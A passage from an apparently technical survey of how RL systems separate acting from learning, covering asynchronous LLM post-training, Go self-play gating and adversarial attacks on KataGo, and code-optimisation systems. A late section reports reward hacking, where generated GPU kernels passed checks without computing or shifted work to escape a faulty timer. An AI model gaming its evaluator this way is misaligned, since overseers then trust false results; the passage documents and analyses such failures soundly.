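Xu and colleagues' theory includes the bias from stale data but does not calculate how it grows with delay. He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, published in October, derive an explicit bound for a method of their own. The quantity on the left is the average squared gradient, which is zero when the policy has reached a point where small changes no longer help:

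average ‖∇J‖² ≤ constant × [ 1/(ηN) + (1 + ε)η + (1 + ε)³ η⁴ τ₄ / log²(1 + 2ε) ]

N is the number of updates, η the step size, τ₄ the average of the fourth power of the delay, and 1 + ε the cap on the importance ratios. Without the cap, the ratios would correct the delay on average, but they could make the updates extremely erratic. In this analysis, the delay does harm only through the bias the cap introduces. Doubling every delay makes the last term 16 times as large. Halving the step size cancels this increase but also makes the first term larger.

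If the step size and cap are chosen well, delays can grow roughly as N^(3/8), where N is the number of updates in the run, without changing the rate of convergence. This works out to a delay of about 13 updates in a run of 1,000 and 32 in a run of 10,000, but the formula omits constants, so these numbers are not safe limits for an actual model. The proof also assumes that an answer's delay does not systematically affect which data reach the learner.

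He and colleagues use the bound to design a cap on the average ratio of a group of answers to the same question. If the average is above 1 + ε, their method scales all the ratios down by the same factor. Suppose four answers have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6, and the cap is 1.2. The average is 2, so the method multiplies each ratio by 0.6, giving 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.6. Another method, TIC-GRPO, evaluates each answer separately and would discard the one with a ratio of 6.

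They tested the methods in a simulated system where longer answers arrived later. Delays averaged about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others, far longer than in Xu and colleagues' tests. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics tests, with several answers sampled per question.

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
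| Plain GRPO | 21.64 | 28.00 | 36.08 |
| GAC | 21.54 | 28.84 | 35.56 |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.84 | 51.75 | 57.99 |
| Group cap | 41.47 | 56.20 | 59.62 |

GAC, which had removed nearly all the damage at a lag of 16, made almost no difference here. Xu and colleagues had left more extreme staleness for future work. The group cap's small lead over TIC-GRPO on the largest model comes from the developers' own tests, but both methods beat plain GRPO by a wide margin at every model size.

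He and colleagues prefer a correction of this kind to a strict limit on staleness. Long answers take longer to write, so a system that discards late answers trains disproportionately on short ones. Hu and colleagues make the same objection to systems that generate more answers than they need and drop the slowest, because long answers often contain the reasoning that the model is supposed to learn. DORA keeps the long answers by delaying newer versions of the model when necessary, so a strict limit on staleness can cause delays instead of lost data.

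## Evidence from Go and chess programs

Programs that learn Go and chess by playing against themselves also train on data from older versions of their policy. Some add a gate, a test that a newly trained network must pass before it generates games. The leading programs differ in how strict this gate is, so comparing their records could show the effect of separating learning from acting.

### Three training loops

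DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, divide each iteration of its training into three phases:

1. In self-play, the best network so far plays against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose each move. The positions, search results and outcomes go into a replay buffer.
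2. In optimisation, the learner draws random positions from the buffer and trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of the game. It saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates.
3. In evaluation, the checkpoint plays a match against the best network and replaces it if it wins at least 55% of the games.

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, had no third phase. Silver, Hubert and colleagues updated a single network continually and generated games with its latest weights, though these could lag somewhat behind the learner's (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In a later chess run, described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), self-play switched to a newer network only once every 1,000 updates. Each update used 4,096 positions from a buffer of a million, so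 the learner sampled each position about four times between switches.

A lag of up to 1,000 updates is not directly comparable to the lag of 8 that made Xu and colleagues' language model collapse. AlphaZero's training targets also make lag less harmful, because the moves a search favored are usually still good when the network that guided it is out of date.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a lighter gate than AlphaGo Zero. Its developer averaged recent snapshots of the network to produce each candidate, which then had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the network in use (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Moves in these games used less search than most recorded self-play moves and left out the random exploration. Self-play, training and testing ran at the same time on different processors, so the gate delayed the switch to a new network without stopping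 acting or learning.

### How strict a gate is

*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) describes a general form of the gate, where a new network must win more than a fraction u of its games. The number of games also matters, because the result of a short match depends partly on luck. The table below gives the chance of passing two such tests, calculated from the binomial distribution. A version of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, used the first test, and KataGo used the second.

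| Candidate's true chance of winning a game | Passes with 220 wins in 400 | Passes with 100 wins in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 53% |
| 52% | 12% | 74% |
| 55% | 52% | 93% |

The strict test almost never accepts a weaker network, but it also rejects most small improvements. KataGo's test accepts most small improvements and about half of all candidates that are no better than the current network. It mainly guards against a bad network filling the buffer with bad games.

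The gated player in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) can keep small improvements even when a candidate fails, because it stores its latest weights separately from its best ones. Training can continue on the latest weights while the best weights generate the games. A 52% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 14 points on the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into expected results. Three such gains add up to 42 points, or a 56% chance, and a candidate with that lead would pass the strict test about two times in three. The player also ends each match as soon as one side is ahead by a statistically clear margin, so a much stronger challenger does not have to play hundreds of games.

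### Strength with and without a gate

AlphaZero shows that a program can become extremely strong without a gate. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, though with so few games its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. It also beat the leading conventional programs of the time, with 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish in chess, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo in shogi.

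The Go result does not show the effect of the gate alone, because AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo Zero in several other ways. It predicted the expected outcome, including draws, instead of the probability of winning. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board, whereas AlphaGo Zero had trained on eight rotated and reflected versions of each position. Its search settings were mostly the same for every game, while AlphaGo Zero's had been tuned. The two programs also trained on different hardware. Silver and colleagues report no comparison of AlphaZero trained with and without the gate, which would have isolated its effect.

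KataGo doesn't settle the question either. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of the DeepMind programs, using about 1.4 GPU-years of computing instead of 74. In a match with equal search, it won 239 of 400 games. Wu removed six groups of features in separate training runs, and each removal increased the computation needed to reach the same strength by 25% to 65%. None of these runs removed the gate, which used only 2 of the 28 GPUs, so they don't show how much it helped.

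### What a match against the last champion can miss

A gate compares a candidate only with the current champion, which can give a misleading picture of progress. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained their version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board in cycles of 2,000 self-play games, followed by training and a 400-game match. When progress stalled, they enlarged the network or reduced the step size, and they stopped after 40 consecutive cycles without a promotion. By then the program had played 1.4 million games and promoted fewer than 60 of about 700 candidates.

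Adding up the results of the promotion matches gave one of the last networks a rating of about 4,700. But the best network won only 48% of its games against an opponent from a separate family of programs, rated at about 3,000. Pasqualini and colleagues had expected the match-based ratings to be too high. A candidate that is no stronger than the champion will sometimes win 55% of its games by luck, and each such promotion adds at least 35 points to the apparent rating. The program had also been trained to maximise its winning margin, an unusual target that the experiment was designed to test, so its weak final play is not evidence against gating.

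Strength can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Wu and colleagues trained eight AlphaZero-style agents on 9×9 Go and played them against each other. At around iteration 160, every agent won less than half its games against at least one of the others.

One method trained 16 agents together and held a 720-game tournament in each iteration, then replaced the worst three agents with copies of the best three. On the full 19×19 board, this produced a win rate of up to 74% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 47% for an agent that had stopped improving. The method also adjusted the agents' step sizes and loss weights during training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tournaments.

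### Why board games suit separate phases

The rules of a board game provide a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games without danger, on as many machines as its developers can afford. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had the same advantage, though its games ran far more slowly. Testing also takes little compute. Wu and colleagues ran 720 tournament games alongside 5,000 self-play games per iteration on the small board and 10,000 on the large one. By contrast, a 400-episode test on Lange and colleagues' cart and pole would take more than two hours per candidate.

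Go and chess programs can also reset the game at will, whereas a robot that has dropped a glass can't go back and try another grip. A search can return to the same position hundreds of times before the program moves, and a training run can start games from any position. In KataGo's training, Wu branched off from 2.5% of positions to try a different move, which gave the network examples of how to answer moves it would rarely play itself.

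The rules of Go and chess never change, so old games remain valid evidence of how each game works. This is why MuZero Reanalyse can keep learning from them.

Acting nonetheless takes most of the computation in these systems, because every move requires a search that runs the network many times. AlphaZero used 5,000 processors for self-play and 64 newer ones for training, and ELF OpenGo used 2,000 for self-play and 8 for training. As with language models, it makes sense to run self-play and training at the same time and keep only the versions of the network separate.

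### Learning about the current game

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argue that an agent can benefit from continuing to adjust after it has learned a good policy, even when the rules are fixed. They constructed a simple problem with unchanging rules in which an agent that keeps adjusting can beat any algorithm that settles on one solution. They then showed the same advantage in computer Go.

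The reason is limited capacity, as with the agent that could store only one number. A Go program with a small value function has to give each pattern of stones a single value that is right on average. Players normally consider an empty triangle, a clump of three stones, bad shape, but in some positions it is the right move. A program that keeps learning from the current position can raise the pattern's value while the situation lasts.

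Dyna-2 builds this idea into a program with two memories. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, combined them as follows:

Q(s, a) = σ( φ(s, a) · θ + φ(s, a) · θ′ )

Here φ lists which patterns are on the board after the move, θ holds their permanent weights and θ′ their temporary ones. The function σ turns the total of these patterns' weights into a probability of winning. If the only pattern after a move is an empty triangle with a permanent weight of −0.3, the estimate is 43%. Adding a temporary weight of +0.5 raises it to 55%.

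In Go, the program worked like this:

1. Before any match, it learned the permanent weights from 100,000 games of self-play.
2. At the start of each new game, it set all the temporary weights to zero.
3. Before each move, it simulated complete games from the current position. After every simulated move, it applied the SARSA rule to the temporary weights.
4. It chose a real move using both sets of weights, then searched again from the position that followed.

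The Go program had a long offline learning phase before the match and a short burst of learning before every move. It played on a 9×9 board, used nearly a million patterns no larger than 3×3, and could simulate almost 2,000 games a second.

Dyna-2 played against GnuGo, a standard benchmark program, set to level 0. With only its permanent memory, Dyna-2 won 5% of its games. With only its temporary memory, it did slightly better than UCT, then the leading form of tree search, and with both memories it did significantly better than UCT. The 5% figure exaggerates the benefit of learning during play, because the program with only a permanent memory did not look ahead at all. In a fairer comparison with a conventional search that used the same permanent memory and examined every line of play to a fixed depth, Dyna-2 still won by a wide margin. The strongest version combined both memories with the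 conventional search and earned a rating of 2130 on a public server for Go programs, higher than any handcrafted or traditional search program had reached.

### Search as a temporary memory

Modern Go programs do something similar without changing any weights during a game. Silver and colleagues point out that tree search is a special case of Dyna-2 in which the temporary memory is a table with an entry for each position visited. In KataGo, a frozen network supplies the permanent knowledge and the table steers the search. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

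V + 1.1 · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where V is the average result of the lines tried after the move, P is the network's initial probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 visits, A has 80 with an average of 0.50, and B has 20 with an average of 0.62. The formula gives 0.61 for A and 0.72 for B, so the next simulation follows B. The search is overruling the network on the basis of what it has learned about this one position.

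This temporary learning makes a large difference to strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that a 2022 KataGo network played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 search visits per move it played much better than the best humans. Stronger networks have reduced the need to learn during play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents QZero, a program that learned Go from self-play and a replay buffer and played without search in all its evaluations.

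Unlike Dyna-2's temporary weights, the table treats each position separately, so what the program learns about one position does not carry over to similar ones elsewhere in the search tree. Dyna-2 could learn once that it must answer a threat to cut its stones apart, then apply this in many continuations. The table's contents also disappear after the game. During training, the search results become targets for the network, which retains what it learns from them. After deployment, the network is no longer updated, so the program can keep losing in the same way.

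### A weakness that can be exploited repeatedly

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its own search but had no access to the weights. Its first strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

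A new adversary, trained against the version with this rule, exploited a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. A human expert who studied its games won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

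KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even though the network used only modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks on later networks.

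| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack using "gifts" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
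| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

More search makes the attacks harder but does not stop them, even at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer. Retraining KataGo helped more, since the adversary needed further training each time, but each repair worked mainly against attacks that KataGo had already been trained on.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence over nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It usually kept beating all the earlier adversaries, so it had avoided forgetting. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training window large enough to hold data from every round. But the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. An adversary trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% at 512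 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the flaw either.

Freezing the network is only part of the cause. Self-play rarely produces these rings, so the network has had little chance to learn about them. An agent that kept learning from games against itself could have the same gap. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely explanation, because an opponent with the same strength and habits may never expose a shared mistake. The frozen weights make the mistake easier to find and exploit, because an attacker can practise against a copy for months and then use the result in every game.

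The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether the KataGo of 2026 has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, using populations of different players, or updating the defending program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They did not test the last idea, which would require the program to learn during deployment. The updates would have to work quickly to be useful, but in KataGo's official training run, the original adversary's win rate fell gradually over about five months.

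## Evidence from code-optimisation systems

A Go program can measure its strength only against an opponent, but a system that optimises code can measure its success with a clock. Its task is to find a version of a program that computes the same result faster or in less space. Tests check that the result is still correct, and the running time or the size determines the reward. For speed, a typical reward is

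reward = 1 / running time, or 0 if the program fails a test

so a correct program that takes half as long earns twice as much.

Some of these systems train a policy to make decisions about many programs, including code it has never seen. Others need only one fast program and can discard the policy that found it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that such a policy can have a poor average score as long as it produces one exceptional solution. Overfitting to the problem is also harmless, since nobody will use the policy for anything else. Searching for a single program is therefore well suited to learning during the search, and researchers can measure what that learning adds by switching it off.

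### Policies trained before the compiler ships

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. One of its decisions is whether to replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's body, which programmers call inlining. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, trained a neural network to make this decision in LLVM, a widely used compiler, with the aim of producing smaller programs. The ideal reward for inlining one call is

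size saved = caller before − caller after + function (if no other code calls it)

Suppose inlining a 40-byte function into its only caller grows that caller from 100 bytes to 132. The compiler can then delete the original function, so the program shrinks by 8 bytes. If other code also called the function, the original would have to stay, and the program would grow by 32 bytes. These sizes are not available when the compiler decides whether to inline, because it generates machine code later. Trofin and colleagues therefore rewarded the network for the total size saved in each module, a unit of code that the compiler processes together.

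They ruled out learning while the compiler is in everyday use. Developers expect the same input to give the same output every time, which lets them rebuild only the parts of a program that have changed, and learning would also slow compilation. The network learns beforehand, in a loop that alternates between acting and learning:

1. The trainer sends the current policy to many machines.
2. Each machine compiles a sample of modules, makes some decisions at random, and records its decisions and the final sizes.
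3. The trainer updates the policy from these fresh records with PPO and sends out the new version.
4. When training ends, the developers remove the random decisions and build the fixed network into the compiler.

To shorten training, the network began by imitating LLVM's hand-written rules. It then trained on a search application with more than 28,000 modules, and the compiled program was 4.95% smaller than with LLVM's own setting for minimising size. Training took about 12 hours with 100 compilations running in parallel. A larger network, trained by a method that tries random changes to the weights, reduced the size by 5.94% but needed about 60 times as much compilation. In use, the first network adds about 1% to compile time.

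A frozen policy could become less useful as the compiler and the programs change. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested a later network of this type about two years after it was trained. It still reduced the size of more than ten production programs by 8.52% on average. They did not compare it with a retrained network, so the effect of its age is unknown, but it had evidently kept most of its benefit.

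DeepMind's AlphaDev, described in *Nature* in 2023, is an agent related to AlphaZero that built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the finished routines. Programs that use them run ordinary code, without a neural network or any further learning.

### A frozen model with a growing store

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs with a language model whose weights do not change. It works as follows:

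1. A programmer supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores candidates.
2. The system picks programs from its store and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a modified program.
4. The evaluator compiles, tests and scores the new program, which joins the store if it is good enough.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator selecting. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption software on Google's AI chips. In this setup, only top-ranked correct programs return to the store. The system preserves some variety, for example in program length, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve's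 other uses include scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

The system keeps everything it learns about a problem in the store. As with KataGo's search table, none of this improves the network, so the same model starts the next problem without what it found on the last one.

Magellan applies AlphaEvolve to inlining, a task that MLGO had tackled with a neural network. A language model writes C++ inlining rules, and the system rebuilds the compiler with them and measures the programs it produces. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, Magellan took a day and a half to produce rules that made a search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rules did. A second version left the numerical settings to a separate tuning program and passed a 5% reduction in about five hours. Only 13% of its candidates failed to work, compared with over 65% when the language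 model chose the numbers too.

The best rules reduced the size of the production programs by 8.79% on average, slightly more than the neural network's 8.52%. This difference is weak evidence about when a system should learn, because the two approaches also used different rewards and amounts of computation, and both produce a fixed result. The compiler that developers receive contains 143 lines of ordinary code instead of a network, and these lines do not change while it runs.

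Running speed was harder to improve than size because timings are noisy and each one requires running a large program. With the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at 2.4% slower than the hand-written rules. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat the hand-written rules in about a week of searching from scratch. But when Chen and colleagues gave it the best rules found by the older model, it beat the hand-written rules by 0.61%. Both a better generator and a good starting program were necessary in this test, which raises the possibility that a generator could improve by training on the search's own results.

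### Fine-tuning between searches

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that alternates between an evolutionary search phase, in which a language model writes and refines programs, and a phase of fine-tuning on what the search produced. The researchers tested SOAR on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

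Failed attempts are useful in the learning phase because SOAR converts them into new puzzles with known answers. If a puzzle requires the program to rotate each grid but the program reflects it instead, the program is still a correct solution to another puzzle whose answers are the reflected grids. Hindsight experience replay reuses failed attempts in the same way.

SOAR improved over successive rounds with models of several sizes and eventually solved 52% of the public test set. That score combines the effects of search and learning, so it does not show how much a frozen model would have gained from the same computation. The puzzles also reward correct answers rather than speed. Relabelling may help less in code optimisation, where a fast program that computes the wrong thing solves a problem of no practical interest.

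### Learning while searching

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) updates a language model's weights during the search on a single problem. At each step, the system takes 32 programs from a store that can hold 10,000, and the model writes 16 modifications of each. The system scores these 512 programs, adds the valid ones to the store, and uses the scores to update the model with GRPO. It penalises modifications that change nothing or repeat a program already in the store, because the model could otherwise earn a high reward by copying the best program so far.

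The tasks were mathematical constructions rather than speed tests, but in both cases an evaluator gives each program a numerical score. In circle packing, for example, the program must fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Wang and colleagues ran each search both with learning on and with it off. The table shows averages over three runs, and the last column gives the results when the frozen model could write more programs.

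| Task and model size | Learning | Frozen, same number of programs | Frozen, more programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5 billion | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 (3 times as many) |
| Circle packing, 8 billion | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 (1.5 times) |
| Matrix with large determinant, 1.5 billion | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 (3 times) |
| Matrix with large determinant, 8 billion | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 (1.5 times) |
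| Third autocorrelation inequality, 1.5 billion (lower is better) | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 (3 times) |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 8 billion (lower is better) | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 (1.5 times) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, 8 billion | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 (1.5 times) |

When both wrote the same number of programs, the learning model had a better average than the frozen model in all seven comparisons. When the frozen model was allowed to write more programs, it had the better average only once, for the small model on the matrix task, and the best single result there still came from a run with learning.

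Updating the weights takes computation, so runs that do it use more than frozen runs with the same number of programs. The longer frozen runs partly make up for this. Those with three times as many programs used more computation in total if an update takes less than twice as much as writing and scoring its 512 programs. For the larger model, an update would have to take less than about half as much computation as writing and scoring the programs.

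Wang and colleagues also tested what the small model had learned. They took its weights from step 150 of a circle-packing run and used them, without further updates, in a new search. This search progressed faster than one with the original model and reached a better score, although not quite as good as the full run with learning. The same weights also improved average results on other tasks. Training the model only to produce valid edits did no better than leaving it frozen, so the gains came from more than learning the required format.

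The store was just as important. A learning model that began every attempt from the original program did much worse than a frozen model with a store. A model is extremely unlikely to turn a simple program into an advanced one in a single step, so it has few successes to learn from unless it can build on earlier progress.

### A faster GPU program

TTT-Discover, the system that Yuksekgonul and colleagues developed, provides a similar comparison on real code optimisation. Its main speed task was to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for an operation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. Each of its 50 steps works as follows:

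1. The system chooses eight starting points from the store.
2. The language model gpt-oss-120b writes 64 attempts from each one.
3. The system tests and times all 512 attempts and adds them to the store.
4. It makes a single update to the model's weights from the new attempts.

Old programs guide the search, but every update uses fresh data. This avoids most of the staleness that affects systems with separate actors and learners. A whole run costs about $500 in rented computing.

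The learning rule favours exceptional attempts over consistently good ones. An attempt with reward R receives the weight

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

and training makes the attempt more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below, apart from a penalty for moving far from the original model. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 1, 1 and 2. A method that aims for a high average would discourage the first, encourage the last by the same amount, and leave the middle two unchanged. With β = 2, the weights are 0.06, 0.42, 0.42 and 3.10, so training also discourages the two average attempts. The system adjusts β during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too weak a signal once improvements become tiny.

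The formula for choosing starting programs is like the one in KataGo's search, but it uses the best result obtained from each program instead of the average, because one success is enough.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the system and reran it with the same number of attempts. The table shows the running time of the best kernel on an H100 processor, in microseconds. The best human entry in a public competition took 1,371 microseconds.

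| Model | Starting points | Best time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, weights that favour the best attempts | Store | 1,203 |
| Learning, same rule with β fixed | Store | 1,484 |
| Learning, aiming for a high average | Store | 1,986 |
| Frozen | Store | 2,061 |
| Learning, weights that favour the best attempts | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Learning reduced the time by 42% when the system could build on its store, but by only about 1% when it started from scratch each time. With a standard learning objective, it reduced the time by 4%. The benefit therefore depended heavily on both the store and the choice of objective. Each figure is based on the best kernel from a run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.

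The frozen and learning models made the same number of attempts, but the learning model used additional computation for its updates. The experiment therefore shows what learning adds at a fixed number of attempts. It does not show whether a frozen model could match the learning one by using that additional computation for more attempts. ThetaEvolve's longer frozen runs suggest that it often could not, though they used other tasks and much smaller models.

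In the competition's own tests, the kernel took 1,161 microseconds on the H100. On the older A100 it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,532 for the best human entry, even though the system had timed its attempts only on the H100. On another kernel task, none of the system's programs was significantly faster than the best human entry, possibly because training and the competition used different types of processor.

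Comparisons with AlphaEvolve are harder to interpret. For a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, TTT-Discover improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. But 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen gpt-oss-120b had already reached 0.380906, so part of the improvement needed neither learning nor a store. AlphaEvolve's result remained better on the second autocorrelation inequality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer.

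### When a bad trial delays users

For each query, Bao, a research system for the PostgreSQL database, chooses among several ways of guiding the database's planner, then learns from how long the query took. It keeps learning as the workload changes, but it has to try uncertain choices on live queries. A bad choice there keeps someone waiting for an answer, whereas a slow candidate on a test machine wastes only computing time.

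Microsoft's QO-Advisor runs learning and validation in a separate pipeline. It looks for better planning choices for jobs that run repeatedly, tests promising ones outside normal operation, and applies a choice to production jobs only after validation. The validation step works like the gate in self-play, except that each candidate changes how particular jobs run instead of replacing a whole policy. Validating first reduces the risk to users but delays each improvement, and the approach suits repeated jobs better than queries that run only once.

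An agent can also learn first from estimated running times. In *Learning a Partitioning Advisor with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hilprecht, Binnig and Röhm (2019) trained an agent this way to decide how to distribute a database's tables over several machines. If customers' records and their orders are on the same machine, a query that combines them does not have to send data over the network. The agent can also copy a small table to every machine. Different queries run fastest under different arrangements, and the best choice also depends on the hardware.

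In the offline stage, the agent uses a cost model, a formula that predicts running times without moving any data. It changes a simulated data layout one step at a time and learns which changes lower the predicted cost. In an online stage, it deploys layouts and measures the running times of real queries. Doing this for every training step would be impractical, because if each step took 20 minutes to rearrange the data and 20 minutes to run the queries, 1,200 episodes of 100 steps would take about nine years.

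Hilprecht and colleagues shortened online training in several ways. The online stage uses a sample of each table and starts with less random exploration than the offline stage. It stores measured times for reuse and moves a table only when a query needs the new arrangement. It also stops any query once it has run too long for its layout to beat the best one found offline. They calculated the effect of these shortcuts on training time.

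| Shortcuts in use | Online training time |
|---|---|
| Table samples | 1,973 hours |
| Also storing measured times | 844 hours |
| Also moving tables only when necessary | 22.5 hours |
| Also stopping slow queries | 13.3 hours |

On the most complex test database, the online stage found a faster layout than the offline stage had. This layout scored worse under the cost model, so more offline training with that model would not have corrected the mistake. An agent trained online from the start found the same layout, so the offline stage did not change the final layout in this experiment, but it reduced the amount of resource-intensive online training.

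The best layout can depend on the hardware. In a smaller test with three tables, copying one table to every machine was best on a slow network, while splitting it was best on a fast one. The agent chose correctly in both cases after retraining on the new hardware. "Online" here refers to real measurements, not to learning from customers' queries, as Bao does. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could retrain the agent on a copy of the customer's system.

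Netflix used a similar sequence on production machines. *InTune* (Nagrecha, Delgado et al., 2023) describes an agent that divides a machine's processors among the tasks that prepare data for training a recommendation model. The agent learned from records of past jobs, then adjusted its choices online and reached a good allocation within a few minutes. Training jobs ran 1.18 to 2.29 times as fast as with existing tools. Online trials are easier to accept here because a poor allocation delays an internal job without affecting Netflix's viewers.

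### Programs that beat the timer

An optimiser improves whatever its evaluator measures, even if that measure is flawed. In early 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels. Outside users who checked the published kernels found that some results were false. A flaw in the evaluation code had let programs pass the correctness check without doing the required computation, and Sakana acknowledged the error.

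CUDA-L1, a system that trains a language model to write faster kernels for graphics processors, initially used a faulty timer. A graphics processor can work on several queues of instructions at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. Training produced programs that moved their work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. If the computation took 2 milliseconds and handing it to another queue took 0.1, the program would appear 20 times as fast with no real improvement. The developers noticed the pattern and made the timer wait for every queue.

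Smaller errors can change the problem without anyone trying to cheat. Wang and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality contained several mistakes. They corrected these in their own version, so their results for that problem are not comparable with AlphaEvolve's. OpenEvolve's circle-packing test allows circles to overlap by up to a millionth of the square's side. Shrinking all 26 radii by that amount removes the overlap and lowers their sum by 0.000026. The best ThetaEvolve result exceeded AlphaEvolve's by about 0.00012, so it remained better after this correction.

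How a false speed-up spreads depends on whether the model is still learning. If the model is frozen, the cheating program enters the store and may appear in later prompts, but deleting it and its descendants removes the problem. If the model is learning, training also makes it more likely to produce the same cheat again. The skills ThetaEvolve's model learned on one task helped it on another, so a learned cheat could presumably transfer too. Developers would then have to restore an earlier version of the model as well as clean the store.

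Limiting what the agent controls prevents some of these failures. In MLGO and Magellan, the compiler checks whether inlining a call is permissible before the policy decides whether it is worthwhile. A bad policy can therefore make a program larger or slower, but not make it compute the wrong answer. MLGO also limits how much the code can grow, in case the policy performs badly on unfamiliar programs.

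When an agent writes the whole program, a separate test can catch errors that the training evaluator misses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues submitted kernels to the competition's official leaderboard where they could, and the organisers also reviewed the code. They confirmed that the rules allowed the code to use less precise numbers, but warned that this could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

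## Language-model agents that learn between tasks

Unlike TTT-Discover, which changes its model's weights while it works on a problem, most language models in everyday use have fixed weights after release. Anything a user tells them lasts only while it remains in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once. To make some of this experience last, developers have begun to add offline phases between tasks. Depending on the system, this phase rewrites the agent's notes, stores information from recent text in the model's weights, or retrains the model on what its users did.

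### Preparing notes while nobody is waiting

An agent often has the relevant documents or code long before anyone asks a question about them. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, put this idle time to use. Their method replaces one step with two:

usual: T_B(q, c) → a
with preparation: S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

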